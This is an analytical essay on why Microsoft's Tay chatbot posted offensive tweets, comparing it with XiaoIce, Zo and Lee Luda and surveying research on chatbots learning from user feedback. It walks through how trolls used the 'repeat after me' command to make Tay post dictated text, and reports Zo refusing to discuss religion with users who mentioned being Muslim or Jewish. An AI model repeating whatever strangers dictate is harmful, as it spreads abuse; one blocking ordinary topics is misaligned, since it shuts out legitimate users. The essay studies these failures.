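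Miller and colleagues also point to Candid, a social media app whose software learned to recognize hostile posts but never wrote posts itself. They think this achieves much the same goals as Tay with less risk. It is safer, but Microsoft wanted a program that learned to hold a conversation, which software can't do by learning only to classify posts.

Their case for special duties assumes that Tay's offensive tweets came from learning. If many of them came from users telling Tay to repeat a sentence, the bot could have posted those without learning anything, and its unpredictability had little to do with them. That would be a weak defense for Microsoft, because a program that repeats whatever a stranger tells it to is entirely predictable, and one hostile tester could have found the problem quickly.

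## Did Tay learn its offensive tweets or repeat them?

Tay certainly repeated offensive remarks that trolls told it, but it is much harder to show that it learned from them to make such remarks on its own. The usual story is that Twitter users taught Tay to be racist. The Future of Life Institute wrote in *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) that Tay at first simply repeated what trolls told it, and before long had "learned" to make offensive remarks without any goading. But Tay could also have got an offensive remark from material it contained before anyone talked to it.

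### Telling the origins apart

Tweets that users dictated to Tay are the easiest to recognise. The user asks Tay to repeat something, then sends a message, and Tay tweets it back word for word. This can be checked in the full thread, but not from a screenshot of the final tweet alone.

Wording that Tay had before launch may appear in older text. If one of its tweets matches a tweet from February 2016, the month before launch, Tay probably got the sentence from the public data Microsoft had collected. But if Tay assembled a new sentence from words that often occur together, no older tweet will match. The best test then is to ask a copy of Tay saved at launch the same question. If that copy gives a similar answer, Tay didn't need to learn it from users after launch.

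Evidence of live learning has to link two conversations, one in which a user sends Tay a phrase and a later one in which Tay uses it with a second user who hasn't mentioned it. The phrase must also be unusual, which rules out "Hitler was right" because people were tweeting that long before Tay existed.

One developer traced this kind of learning in his own chatbot. His account, from the forum Hacker News, appears on Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science. The bot became "casually racist" a day or two after its release, and the developer found in his logs that its hateful statements about Asians came from one vitriolic user. He left it running to see if it would recover. Months later it was much less racist, though it still lapsed occasionally. People investigating Tay had no such logs, only screenshots and whatever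 Microsoft had not yet deleted from Twitter.

### "Repeat after me"

Thomas reconstructed Tay's first day from Twitter threads and from /pol/, a 4chan board whose users enjoy trolling people they consider conventional. The first /pol/ thread about Tay began at 11:00 on 23 March. For almost six hours, users tried to provoke Tay more or less at random, showing no sign that they knew how it worked. Thomas found that they got plenty of funny replies but did not corrupt the bot. At about 16:50, a Twitter user accidentally discovered the command "repeat after me". At 16:55, someone posted instructions and a demonstration on /pol/.

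These times are probably Pacific, since Know Your Meme's *Tay AI* dates the first thread to about 2 pm Eastern. If so, the instructions appeared just before 8 pm Eastern, and Tay signed off soon after midnight. The trick was therefore widely known for only about the last quarter of Tay's 16 hours. Any earlier offensive tweets had some other cause, unless somebody found the command before the instructions appeared.

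Davi Ottenheimer, whose investigation on Twitter led Thomas to the command, explained how it worked in *Repeat After Me* (2016), on the blog flyingpenguin. The user typed "repeat after me", and Tay replied that it would do its best. The user then typed something offensive, and Tay posted it. Many users took a screenshot of only the last step. Ottenheimer compared this to recording your own voice, playing it back and claiming that the tape recorder is alive.

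*How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, a BuzzFeed News article, includes an exchange in which a user tried to get an anti-Semitic remark out of Tay. Tay replied that it wasn't one to comment on such issues, so the user told it to "repeat after me" and got the remark. Whatever made Tay decline at first evidently did not apply to text it was repeating. In this conversation, at least, Tay had not yet learned to make anti-Semitic remarks on its own, or the user wouldn't have needed the command. BuzzFeed nevertheless presented the repeat-after-me game as a way of training Tay, and wrote that it absorbed the hate speech and began to "regurgitate" it on its own, although this exchange shows only copying.

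Thomas drew the same conclusion at first. He wrote that Tay added the dictated text to its language system, where it could reuse the words and combine them with others, and that further trolling reinforced them. If so, a slogan that one troll dictated could later have appeared in a stranger's conversation. At 5:25 pm the same day, he added a note saying he now thought his explanation was wrong. He had searched for cases in which Tay used dictated text later and found none. Tay seemed to repeat the text once, when told to, and trolls then spread the screenshots.

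His search was informal and Microsoft had been deleting tweets, so he may have missed cases where Tay reused dictated text. But the writers who say Tay did this offer little proof. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, started from the marketing claim that chatting would make Tay smarter and inferred that it must have drawn on racist messages when answering other people. Know Your Meme reports that Tay began to bring up /pol/'s favourite themes with people who hadn't mentioned them. That would be evidence of learning, but the site supports it with an image from 4chan and doesn't identify the earlier messages that Tay supposedly learned from.

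*Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) still repeats the claim that Tay trained on the messages Twitter users sent it. Its examples of the resulting tweets include the one about smoking cannabis, which Tay posted during its accidental return a week later.

### Did the command come from ALICE?

Microsoft has not explained where "repeat after me" came from. Thomas thought the phrase was too much like an order to have emerged from a system trained to chat. He guessed that a programmer had written it as a fixed rule early in development and that nobody had removed it before release.

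One of his readers then remembered that some chatbots of the late 1990s had a similar feature. These bots used AIML, a markup language in which a programmer writes a pattern for the user's message and a template for the reply. ALICE, a free chatbot that anyone can adapt, also uses AIML. Thomas followed this up in *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016). He found a set of rules online, derived from a 2001 version of ALICE, with entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this". When he tried the phrases on a public version of ALICE, it echoed the text he typed after "repeat this" but answered "repeat after me" with three dots. The reply in the older rules was a longer brush-off that asked the user not to play word games. He inferred from this that Tay's fixed rules came from ALICE or a similar AIML library.

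This is weak evidence. The phrase that worked on Tay did not work on ALICE. Tay also replied to accept the request and took the text from a later message, while ALICE echoed text from the same message. Microsoft could have rewritten the rule, but then the only link between the two bots would be that both respond to a common English phrase. Thomas acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code or test results and said that he might be wrong.

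Microsoft may have thought repeating things would be fun. Alex Kantrowitz, who wrote BuzzFeed's article, said in NPR's *Internet Trolls Turn A Computer Into A Nazi* (2016) that the company had programmed Tay with "a repeat-after-me game". Such a game would fit well with Tay's jokes and horoscopes, but TNW (2016) didn't include one in its launch-day list of things Tay could do on command, and Kantrowitz didn't say how he knew about it.

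Whether the command was a leftover or a game matters more for judging Microsoft's testing than for what Tay learned, because Tay had the command from the start in both cases. Peter Lee's apology didn't settle the question, because he didn't identify the vulnerability he blamed. Thomas thought it was the command. Business Insider, in *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* (2016), thought the weakness was that Tay didn't understand what it was talking about.

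### How much was dictation?

Ottenheimer made the strongest claim, writing that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets, which could be a large part of Tay's 96,000, and that dictation was "almost always" the cause of the objectionable ones. But he gave no exact count, and didn't explain how he had selected the tweets or which ones he considered objectionable. He had posted examples of tweets and private-message sessions, which he called a "small non-random sample", to draw attention to the command. These are good evidence of how the trick worked, but not of how often people used it.

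Others who looked at the tweets were more cautious. The Verge, in *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), searched Tay's timeline and concluded that "many" of the nastiest tweets were copies, while some of the weirder ones had come unprompted. The Guardian (2016) thought Tay was repeating users "in most cases", and Business Insider wrote that it did so in "some - but not all" cases. Ottenheimer cited The Verge as agreeing with him but left out its sentence about unprompted tweets.

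Dictation therefore explains a large share of the offensive tweets, and quite possibly most of them. Even a very high share would not rule out learning, however. If, for example, Tay posted 2,000 offensive tweets and users dictated 98% of them, Tay would have produced the other 40 in some other way, and any evidence of learning would have to come from those.

Some of the rest came from another game, in which Tay could circle a face in a photo and post a message over it. When someone sent it a picture of Hitler, Tay added the caption "swag alert". BuzzFeed shows Tay playing the same game with a picture of Donald Trump. Smerity writes in *TayAndYou* that the feature had only a small number of phrases to choose from. The Hitler caption was a stock joke, so nobody had to dictate it or teach it to Tay.

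### Ricky Gervais and the Holocaust

The best-known reply that no user had dictated came when someone asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Ottenheimer dismissed this as an illogical reply from an "invested attack". The Guardian, however, called the conversation "fairly banal", and Tay's other tweets in it included "new phone who dis?" Thomas recovered the thread from Google's cache and confirmed that nobody had used the command in it.

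He thought Tay had filled in a sentence pattern with words that often appear together. He suggested that if the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have answered that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. This explanation is plausible, and it doesn't depend on trolls. Trolls did send Tay many messages about Hitler that day, which might have made his name more likely to come up. But people had been arguing online about Hitler, atheism and totalitarianism for years, so the public data could easily have supplied all three. Showing that Tay learned this from its users would require an earlier message to Tay with similar wording, and neither Thomas nor The Guardian reports one.

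Smerity searched older tweets for the source of Tay's replies and showed that one seemingly witty reply duplicated a response someone had posted a month earlier. He wrote that most of the replies that attracted attention, whether clever or offensive, were almost exact repeats like this one, and that Tay may have done no live learning. It is much more likely that Microsoft had collected the old tweet than that a user had pasted it into a message to Tay. On its website, as quoted by Snopes (2016), the company called anonymized public data Tay's "primary data source". However, this was the only match Smerity displayed, and he gave none for a racist reply.

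It is harder to tell whether Tay learned or repeated its reply about the Holocaust, "it was made up". Jackman (2016), in *Microsoft deletes racist and antisemitic tweets from new Twitter bot 'Tay'*, reports that when another user asked Tay whether it thought the Holocaust was a lie, it answered "i don't believe it". Jackman took this as a sign that Tay's answers were mixed, but the reply could mean either that the Holocaust was not a lie or that it never happened.

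Both are stock phrases that would fit almost any question about whether something is true. A program could answer "Did the moon landing happen?" with "it was made up" without having picked up anything about the Holocaust. New America attributes the reply to word associations from Tay's training material and from what it encountered afterwards, which leaves both origins open. The time of the tweet doesn't help much either, because Twitter displays times in the viewer's own time zone. A screenshot on Know Your Meme shows 10:25 pm. If it was taken in New York, Tay replied two and a half hours after /pol/ learned about the command, but if it was taken in London, Tay replied before /pol/ knew.

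The Verge found other replies that nobody had dictated and that contradicted each other. Within 15 hours Tay called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer", and wrote "i love feminism now". In one tweet it called Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, "a stunning, beautiful woman", and in another it denied that she was a real woman. The Verge suspected that some of the abuse was "sinking in". If so, hostile replies should have become more common during the day, but The Verge didn't give the times of these tweets. "I love feminism now" could just as well be a sentence that a stranger once wrote about herself as a change in Tay's view. Cleverbot contradicts itself in much the same way.

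Even a clear shift in Tay's answers over the day would be hard to interpret. Users who protested under the hashtag #JusticeForTay believed that Microsoft staff were editing its replies. If they were right, an employee might have caused a change in its answers about feminism.

Microsoft's statement that Thursday is probably the best evidence for live learning, because the company knew how Tay worked. Microsoft said that "as it learns", Tay gave some inappropriate responses, which were "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". This sounds like an admission that Tay learned from users, but the second phrase would also describe the tweets of a bot that repeated whatever people dictated. Microsoft didn't say in the statement what Tay had learned, or whether anything it learned from one user had affected its replies to another.

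### "Tay is a search engine"

An anonymous commenter on Thomas's first post claimed to have worked on Tay in its early stages at Microsoft Research and to have left over the project's direction. The commenter wrote that "Tay is a search engine" and had nothing to do with AI, and compared blaming Tay for its tweets to blaming Google for an offensive result after a googlebomb, a prank in which people plant links to push a page to the top of the results for some phrase. Thomas had no way to check the story. He asked whether Tay had used ALICE, but the only comment below his question has been deleted by its author.

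The description is believable, since Microsoft based Tay on XiaoIce, which retrieved some of its replies. Retrieval would explain why Smerity found a word-for-word match with an old tweet. He guessed instead that Tay was a neural network that composed replies one word at a time, in which case it must have memorised the tweet. Retrieval could even explain the Gervais reply, if somebody had once tweeted that sentence as a joke.

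But we can't tell from the comment whether Tay learned from its users. A search engine's results depend on its index, and Google keeps adding pages to it. Googlebombs work because outsiders can change the results, just as Cleverbot's visitors can change its replies. The important question is whether the messages people sent Tay on Wednesday went into its store that day, and someone who left the project early might not know.

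### Four tweets

| Tweet | Most likely origin | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call for genocide | Dictation | Fairly high | Business Insider thought a user had asked Tay to repeat it, and other threads follow the same pattern |
| "swag alert" on a photo of Hitler | A caption from before launch | High | Tay played the same game with other faces, using a few stock phrases |
| Ricky Gervais and the "inventor of atheism" | Material from before launch | Moderate | Thomas saw the thread, which had no command, and nobody has found a similar message from a user |
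| "it was made up" | Material from before launch | Low | The phrase fits many questions, but trolls were also sending Tay Nazi slogans that day |

The most widely quoted tweet, which blamed George W. Bush for 9/11 and praised Hitler and Trump, is missing from the table because news reports quote it without the preceding messages. Its wording doesn't show whether Tay learned or repeated it. It reads like something a troll would dictate, but so did many other tweets in 2016, including ones that Microsoft may have collected.

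### What Microsoft's records could settle

Tay repeated text on command, and many of its worst tweets came about this way, but it also produced some offensive replies without dictation. Nobody has published conversations showing that one user's words changed what Tay told another, so the popular claim that Twitter taught Tay to be racist remains unproven. Smerity's suggestion that Tay did no live learning is also unproven, since he couldn't see inside the system either.

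Microsoft could settle most of this with records it has not released. The code for "repeat after me" would show whether Tay saved the text it repeated. A complete log of messages, with times and threads, would show how many offensive tweets users dictated, and a record of staff edits would show which changes in Tay's replies came from staff rather than users. The most useful records would be two copies of Tay, one from the morning of 23 March and one from just before Microsoft took it offline. Researchers could ask each copy a thousand times whether the Holocaust happened, since a chatbot's answers may vary. If the earlier copy answered "it was made up" as often as the later one, users hadn't taught Tay that answer. If only the later copy gave it, and no employee had changed anything relevant in between, users probably had taught it.

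## Why did XiaoIce, Zo and Lee Luda fare differently from Tay?

Tay lasted 16 hours. Microsoft built it with technology from XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot that had already been running for almost two years and had attracted 660 million users by July 2018. Zo, Tay's American successor, stayed online from December 2016 until 2019. Lee Luda, from the South Korean startup Scatter Lab, lasted less than three weeks, even though it apparently learned nothing from the people who chatted with it. XiaoIce took most of its replies from its own past conversations and still outlasted Lee Luda, which suggests that learning from strangers is not enough to ruin a chatbot.

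### How XiaoIce picks a reply

XiaoIce first rewrites the user's message so that it makes sense on its own. When one user wrote that he neither liked nor disliked "him", the program replaced the pronoun with Ashin, the singer they had been discussing. According to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), it then labels the message with its topic, its mood and information about the user. It also describes the reply needed, which might be cheerful and must suit an 18-year-old girl, the character Microsoft gave XiaoIce.

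The program then collects candidate replies from three sources. It retrieves up to 400 from a store of messages paired with replies, and up to 400 more from a store of single sentences taken from public lectures and news reports. Because these sentences aren't paired with messages, the program also searches for related topics, such as the Great Wall when a user writes "tell me about Beijing". Finally, a neural network trained on the message-reply pairs composes up to 20 new replies.

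A ranking model scores all the candidate replies on how well they fit the message, the earlier conversation and XiaoIce's character. It learned from examples that people had graded 0, 1 or 2. For the message "I did not pass the exam", "It depends on whom you compare against" got 0, "Don't worry, try it next time" got 1, and "At least you don't have to wonder if you can pass" got 2. XiaoIce picks at random among the candidates that score above a threshold. If there are none, or if the user's message contains something improper, it sends a canned response such as "let us talk about something else".

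In a test on 4,000 conversations, three judges graded replies on the same scale. Replies retrieved from the paired store averaged 0.87, those from the neural network 0.40, and those from the two together 1.09. Microsoft added the network to XiaoIce only in August 2017, so in Tay's time XiaoIce chose its replies from existing sentences. This makes the anonymous claim that "Tay is a search engine" somewhat more believable, although Microsoft may have changed the design for Tay.

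### Seventy percent from its own conversations

Microsoft first filled XiaoIce's store of conversation pairs from social networks, forums and news comments. After launch, it added XiaoIce's own conversations, which amounted to more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. Those conversations supplied 70% of XiaoIce's replies.

A filter keeps each pair only if the reply is empathetic and suits XiaoIce's character. It also removes personal information, inappropriate content, garbled text and spelling mistakes. Microsoft had chosen the character partly for its manners. It examined conversations by millions of people and marked users as "desired" if they didn't swear, bully or make inappropriate requests. Most of these users were young women, so Microsoft made XiaoIce a young woman.

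Zhou and colleagues don't say who speaks first in XiaoIce's stored pairs, which greatly affects what a troll could do. If a pair is a user's message and XiaoIce's answer, XiaoIce mostly reuses its own lines, and a troll can supply only the prompt. If it is XiaoIce's line and the user's answer, as in Cleverbot, XiaoIce could repeat a troll's words to strangers. Zhou and colleagues also don't explain how soon a new conversation enters the store, so XiaoIce may have learned live or in batches. In all these cases, the filter should reject an obvious insult because it doesn't sound like a kind 18-year-old. A harmless-looking line is harder to stop, as it was for Jabberwacky's filters.

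### Conversation turns per session

Microsoft's target for XiaoIce was conversation turns per session, the average number of exchanges in one sitting. A bot can easily raise this number by answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which makes the user type again. Microsoft therefore averaged over millions of users for one to six months, long enough for people bored with such replies to stop coming back.

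The first version of XiaoIce, in May 2014, averaged 5 turns per conversation. The average rose to 7 that July, 19 in August 2015 and 23 in August 2016, where it stayed for the next two versions. In Microsoft's user study, conversations between people averaged 9.

These numbers are good evidence that people liked talking to XiaoIce, but weak evidence of how well it behaved. A troll who spends 40 turns trying to get a slur out of a bot raises its average, and so does a lonely user who can't stop talking to it. Zhou and colleagues worried about addiction and limited sessions to 30 minutes after finding conversations that had lasted many hours.

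### "My China Dream"

XiaoIce also avoided certain subjects. In November 2016, CNNMoney and China Digital Times reported that it dodged questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and a nickname for President Xi Jinping. It answered one message containing the words "topple the Communist Party" with "Am I stupid? Once I answer you'd take a screengrab". Microsoft said it filtered "a range of topics" but would not list them, according to *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* (Lui, 2016).

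The filters didn't prevent a political scandal. In March 2017 the Chinese company Tencent added XiaoIce and another bot, BabyQ, to its messaging service QQ (BBC, *Chinese chatbots shut down after anti-government posts*, 2017). That summer, users posted conversations in which BabyQ answered "no" when asked if it loved the Communist Party, and XiaoIce said its dream was to go to America. Tencent took both bots offline, which it confirmed to Reuters without giving a reason (*Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas*, 2017). Liu writes in *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’* that it is unclear whether Tencent was censoring itself or following a government order.

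Reporters received the sentence about America as a screenshot, and nobody has traced its source. Many people might type something similar about their own plans, but it became political because "China Dream" is one of Xi's slogans. The version of XiaoIce on WeChat, Tencent's other messaging app, stayed up. When Reuters asked it about Chinese politics, it replied that it was "too young to understand".

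### Zo refuses to talk

Microsoft released Zo on the messaging app Kik nine months after Tay. Wheelwright (2017) reports in *One year after Tay, Microsoft is still big on bots* that Zo was also based on XiaoIce. Xuedong Huang, a senior AI researcher at Microsoft, admitted that the company had not done "a super, super good job" with Tay and said it was doing much better with Zo.

Zo differed most obviously from Tay in refusing to discuss politics. When asked whether Donald Trump was racist, it replied "that kinda language is just not a good look", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*. It also wouldn't discuss Brexit or Black Lives Matter.

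Zo still made offensive remarks. In July 2017 a reporter sent it the name "Sarah palin", and it declined to talk politics. He then asked what it thought about healthcare. Zo answered, "The far majority practise it peacefully but the quaran is very violent", as quoted in Neowin's *Shades of Tay*. A simple word filter would have missed this, because the question contains no sensitive word and the reply misspells its only one, "Quran".

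Trolls probably had nothing to do with Zo calling the Quran violent. Microsoft had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo, according to BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft's Chatbot Zo Calls the Quran Violent*, and said Zo's personality came from publicly available conversations and some private chats. The reply reads like half of an online argument about Islam, so it may well have come from that material. Microsoft said such replies were rare and that it had taken action. It also said the problem with them was that they wouldn't encourage anyone to keep chatting, which fits its practice of counting turns per session.

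### What the blocked words cost

Zo's refusals also hurt people who meant no harm. A reporter for Quartz tested Zo for more than a year. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", it gave a sympathetic reply and asked what had happened. When she wrote that she got bullied for being Muslim, one of its answers was "so i really have no interest in chatting about religion". Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* also reports that Zo gave a dismissive reply when she mentioned that a song had played at her bar mitzvah, but replied cheerfully to a message about having church on Sunday. If she kept bringing up a blocked subject, it left the chat with "like im better than u bye". After Quartz asked Microsoft about this, Zo's responses to a few words became milder, but its responses to most of them did not.

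*Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes a public blocklist, or list of forbidden words, for Twitter bots. It rejects any tweet that contains an entry, even inside a longer word. One entry is a slur that forms the first four letters of "Pakistan", so a bot using the list can never tweet the country's name. Kazemi, who created the list, knew this and accepted it because he preferred losing some innocent words to letting a slur through. Schlesinger and colleagues object that blocking the name makes a country and its diaspora invisible.

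Matching whole words instead of parts of words can solve Kazemi's problem. Zo's problem is harder because Zo recognised the word "Muslim" correctly but treated it the same way in a confession, a joke or an insult.

To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 teenagers mention being Muslim to Zo in a week and another 50 people use the word to bait it. If Zo would have said something awful to one baiter in ten, blocking the word prevents five awful replies but snubs 1,000 teenagers. A company might still choose the block because any of those five replies could become a headline, while most of the teenagers will tell nobody.

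Blocklists also miss offensive replies made of ordinary words. Schlesinger and colleagues asked Zo what it thought of A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian hip-hop group that draws on First Nations music. Zo answered with "Choctaw", the name of an unrelated people from the southeastern United States. No sensible blocklist would include that name, but the researchers found the reply disrespectful, as if one indigenous nation were much like another.

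"Let's Talk About Race: Identity, Chatbots, and AI" proposes training chatbots on conversations in which people discuss race well, and passing difficult subjects to specialised bots. This would address the cause, which was a gap in the training data, since Zo recognised plenty of white electronic musicians but few black hip-hop artists. But no such bot was built or tested for the paper, and somebody would have to pay people to collect the conversations. The paper also doesn't show that a bot trained this way would resist trolls, who were presumably Microsoft's main reason for blocking the subjects.

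### Lee Luda and other people's messages

Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, or Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. More than 750,000 people used it in less than a month. In early January, people complained that it made racist and homophobic remarks and insulted disabled people. On a web forum, some users also swapped tips for drawing it into sexual conversations. On 11 January, Scatter Lab was considering a suspension, according to Hwang's *'AI Iruda' Developer, "Considering Temporary Service Suspension"... Statement Scheduled for This Afternoon*. The company then took the bot offline.

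Lee Luda was a retrieval chatbot whose replies came from people who had never talked to it. Its developer, Scatter Lab, ran two other apps, Text At and Science of Love, which collected users' conversations from the messaging service KakaoTalk. South Korea's privacy regulator found that the company had trained Lee Luda on 9.4 billion of these messages from 600,000 users. The company had also stored 100 million messages by women in their twenties for Lee Luda to use as replies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. The regulator's findings don't mention Lee Luda learning live from its own users.

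A homophobic reply could therefore have been something a woman once wrote to a friend, or a harmless line of hers that became offensive when the bot reused it in another conversation. Abusive users could steer the bot towards its worst stored lines, but there is no sign that they could add new ones.

The store also created the kind of privacy problem that XiaoIce's filter was supposed to prevent. Scatter Lab had not deleted or encrypted the names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages it used. If a woman had texted her address to her boyfriend, Lee Luda could in principle have sent it to a stranger. The company had also published 1,431 messages containing 22 first names and 34 locations on the code-sharing site GitHub.

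Scatter Lab argued that users had agreed to its terms, which mentioned "New Service Development". On 28 April 2021, the regulator decided that users could not have guessed from this phrase that a chatbot would reuse their private messages. It found eight violations of the privacy law and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, or about $92,900. Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* reported that the company had already decided in January to discard the bot's database and conversation model once the investigations ended. Scatter Lab relaunched Lee Luda in 2022 with a new model that composed its replies.

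Scatter Lab's legal trouble continued after the original bot was shut down. In June 2025 a Seoul court ordered the company to pay up to 400,000 won each to people whose messages it had used. The court rejected the company's argument that the training was scientific research, which would not have required consent. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the judgment as under appeal.

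### Too many differences

| Bot | Channel | Early spread | Known limits on replies | Use of its own conversations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoIce | Private chats, groups, Weibo | 1.5 million chat groups in 72 hours | Character filter, blocked topics | 70% of replies | Removed from QQ in 2017, continued elsewhere |
| Tay | Twitter, Kik, GroupMe | 96,000 tweets in 16 hours | A few canned responses, other filters | Unproven | Offline within a day |
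| Zo | Kik, later several other apps | Gradual | Many blocked topics | Some, but Microsoft didn't explain how | Ran until 2019 |
| Lee Luda | Facebook Messenger | 750,000 users in under a month | Not reported | None reported | Offline in under three weeks |

Tay's public channel can't be the whole explanation, because Lee Luda talked to people privately and still failed. XiaoIce survived on Weibo, a Chinese network much like Twitter, though it is unclear how many of its conversations there were public. Private conversations can also embarrass a bot's maker if users share screenshots. A public channel lets trolls work faster, because they can see which tricks work in other people's threads. The best test would be to compare Tay's behavior on Twitter with its behavior on Kik and GroupMe, where it also ran that day. If it behaved just as badly there, Twitter mattered less than people think,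 but Microsoft has not published those conversations.

A sudden launch doesn't explain much either, since XiaoIce was in 1.5 million chat groups within three days of its launch. Zo's slower start may have helped Microsoft fix mistakes before many people saw them, but Zo also had stricter filters from the beginning, so we can't tell how much the slow start contributed.

The evidence is clearer that learning from users does not by itself determine whether a bot fails. XiaoIce reused its conversations on an enormous scale and lasted for years, while Lee Luda failed without any known learning from its users. Who or what checks a line before the bot can use it seems to matter more. Mitsuku, an award-winning bot on the Pandorabots platform, could remember things within one conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything it would use with other people. Pandorabots' chief executive told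 Quartz that trolls from 4chan had tried several times to corrupt it and failed. Although this is a company's claim about its own product, it is the closest thing here to a test of whether human approval protects a bot from the kind of people who attacked Tay.

Zo and Tay make the best comparison for judging whether filters helped, because they had the same maker, country and language, and BuzzFeed News reports that they shared a "technological backbone". Zo blocked far more subjects and lasted far longer. I expect the blocks helped, but Microsoft had also moved the bot to Kik and presumably dropped the "repeat after me" command, and Zo attracted less attention. Microsoft saw no coordinated attack on Zo, so we don't know whether the blocks would have withstood one.

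The remaining explanations are censorship and culture. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* argues that nobody could teach XiaoIce about Tiananmen because censors would delete the messages. This may well explain why XiaoIce didn't discuss Tiananmen, but not why it avoided sexist insults, which break no political taboo. If platforms also delete embarrassing screenshots, XiaoIce may have misbehaved more often than anyone abroad knows. Political pressure, direct or indirect, probably led to XiaoIce's removal from QQ over a remark that would have gone unnoticed in America.

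Microsoft's Japanese version of XiaoIce, Rinna, shows that the technology could last for years without Chinese censorship. Rinna appeared in 2015 and was still chatting and sending people grocery coupons when Zhou and colleagues described it. But we can't tell whether it lasted because Microsoft's filters were good or because its Japanese users were kind, since Zhou and colleagues don't report how often anyone in Japan tried to make it say something terrible.

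## How can a chatbot learn from users' comments on its replies?

When a user writes "that's not what I asked", the comment shows that the chatbot's last reply was bad. A more helpful comment, such as "you should have told me your favourite food", comes close to supplying a good reply. A chatbot that imitated such comments, as Cleverbot might, would send the same complaints to strangers. From 2016, researchers at Facebook (later Meta) developed several better ways to train chatbots on users' comments.

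### Predicting the teacher's response

Weston (2016), in *Dialog-based Language Learning*, trained a model to predict what a teacher would say about an answer, a method called forward prediction. In a short story from the easier of his two tests, Mary goes to the kitchen and John goes to the bathroom. The teacher asks where Mary is, someone answers "bedroom", and the teacher responds "No, the answer is kitchen." The model reads the story, the question and the answer, and has to predict the teacher's response.

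It begins by giving each possible answer a probability, using only the story and the question. It then combines the answers into a weighted sum, with a marker attached to the answer actually given:

o = Σ pᵢ (yᵢ + β·gᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of answer i, yᵢ is a list of numbers that represents that answer, β is the marker, and gᵢ is 1 for the answer given and 0 for the others. Suppose the model assigns "kitchen" a probability of 90% and "bedroom" 2%. If the answer given was "kitchen", the sum contains 0.9β, and if it was "bedroom", only 0.02β. The final layers learn that a lot of β goes with "yes" and very little with "no". After training, Weston removes those layers, and the rest of the network answers questions.

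The model becomes good at answering by learning to predict whether the teacher will say "yes" or "no", which it can't do without computing the right answer. It never learns that "yes" is better than "no", so the method should work equally well with a teacher who always swapped the two words.

In one version of the test, the teacher corrected wrong answers but gave no separate reward for right ones. Forward prediction reached 98% to 100% accuracy on the stories, even when only 1% of the answers in the training data were right. A method that learned only by imitating rewarded answers had no examples to learn from and scored 20% to 29%. On a harder set of questions about films, forward prediction reached 53% to 60%, while a model that imitated an expert reached 80%.

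Accuracy depended on what the comments said. When the teacher said only whether an answer was right or wrong, and 1% of the answers were right, accuracy on the stories fell to 30%. The teacher was a program with a few stock phrases, not a human user, and the answers it commented on came from a fixed source rather than from the model.

### When the teacher stops saying no

In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016), Li, Miller and colleagues let the model give its own answers. The model answered a large batch of questions, the scripted teacher commented on its answers, and the researchers retrained the model and repeated the process. With forward prediction, the model's accuracy on the stories reached 100% in the third round but fell to 30% in the fourth.

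The model's answers had become so good that the teacher rarely said "no". A model trained on those comments could predict them well by always predicting "yes", without determining where Mary was. Its bad answers then led to many corrections again, so its accuracy recovered to 100% in the fifth round, but it fell to 29% in the sixth.

Li and colleagues found two ways to stop this. Training equally on each kind of comment kept accuracy at 97% or higher, and having the model answer half the questions at random kept it at 95% or higher. Random answers to a quarter of the questions weren't enough. Balancing the comments is much better for a public chatbot, since its users would have to put up with the random answers.

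The team then replaced the script with crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers commented on 10,000 of the model's answers about films, using more varied language than the script had. One pointed out that the question "asked for a genre not name". A model trained on 1,000 questions with known answers scored 33.3%. Adding the comments to its training raised this to 43.1%, whereas adding only right-or-wrong marks for the same 10,000 answers raised it to 37.5%.

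This is good evidence that comments can carry more information than marks, but the workers had the correct answers in front of them. An ordinary user who asks who wrote a film usually doesn't know, so they can't correct a plausible wrong name. The researchers also told the workers to vary their responses and warned them that work with too much copying would be rejected.

### The self-feeding chatbot

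Small talk has no list of correct answers, so the "self-feeding" chatbot in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) uses the user's messages to decide what to learn from. It starts with conversations between pairs of crowdworkers and 1,000 examples from workers who rated an early version's replies from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a rating of 1 as dissatisfied and 3 or more as satisfied, and discarded the 2s.

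A classifier learns from these ratings to estimate the user's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. It looks at the bot's last reply and the user's response to it, because people often say when something makes no sense. If the estimate is above 0.5, the program saves the user's response as an example of a good thing to say at that point, and the conversation continues. If it is below 0.5, the bot apologises and asks what it should have said. The program saves the user's answer with the conversation before the bad reply, and the bot asks for a new topic. The researchers occasionally retrain the bot on all the data at once (batch retraining).

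Training combines three tasks:

L = λ₁L(reply) + λ₂L(comment) + λ₃L(satisfaction)

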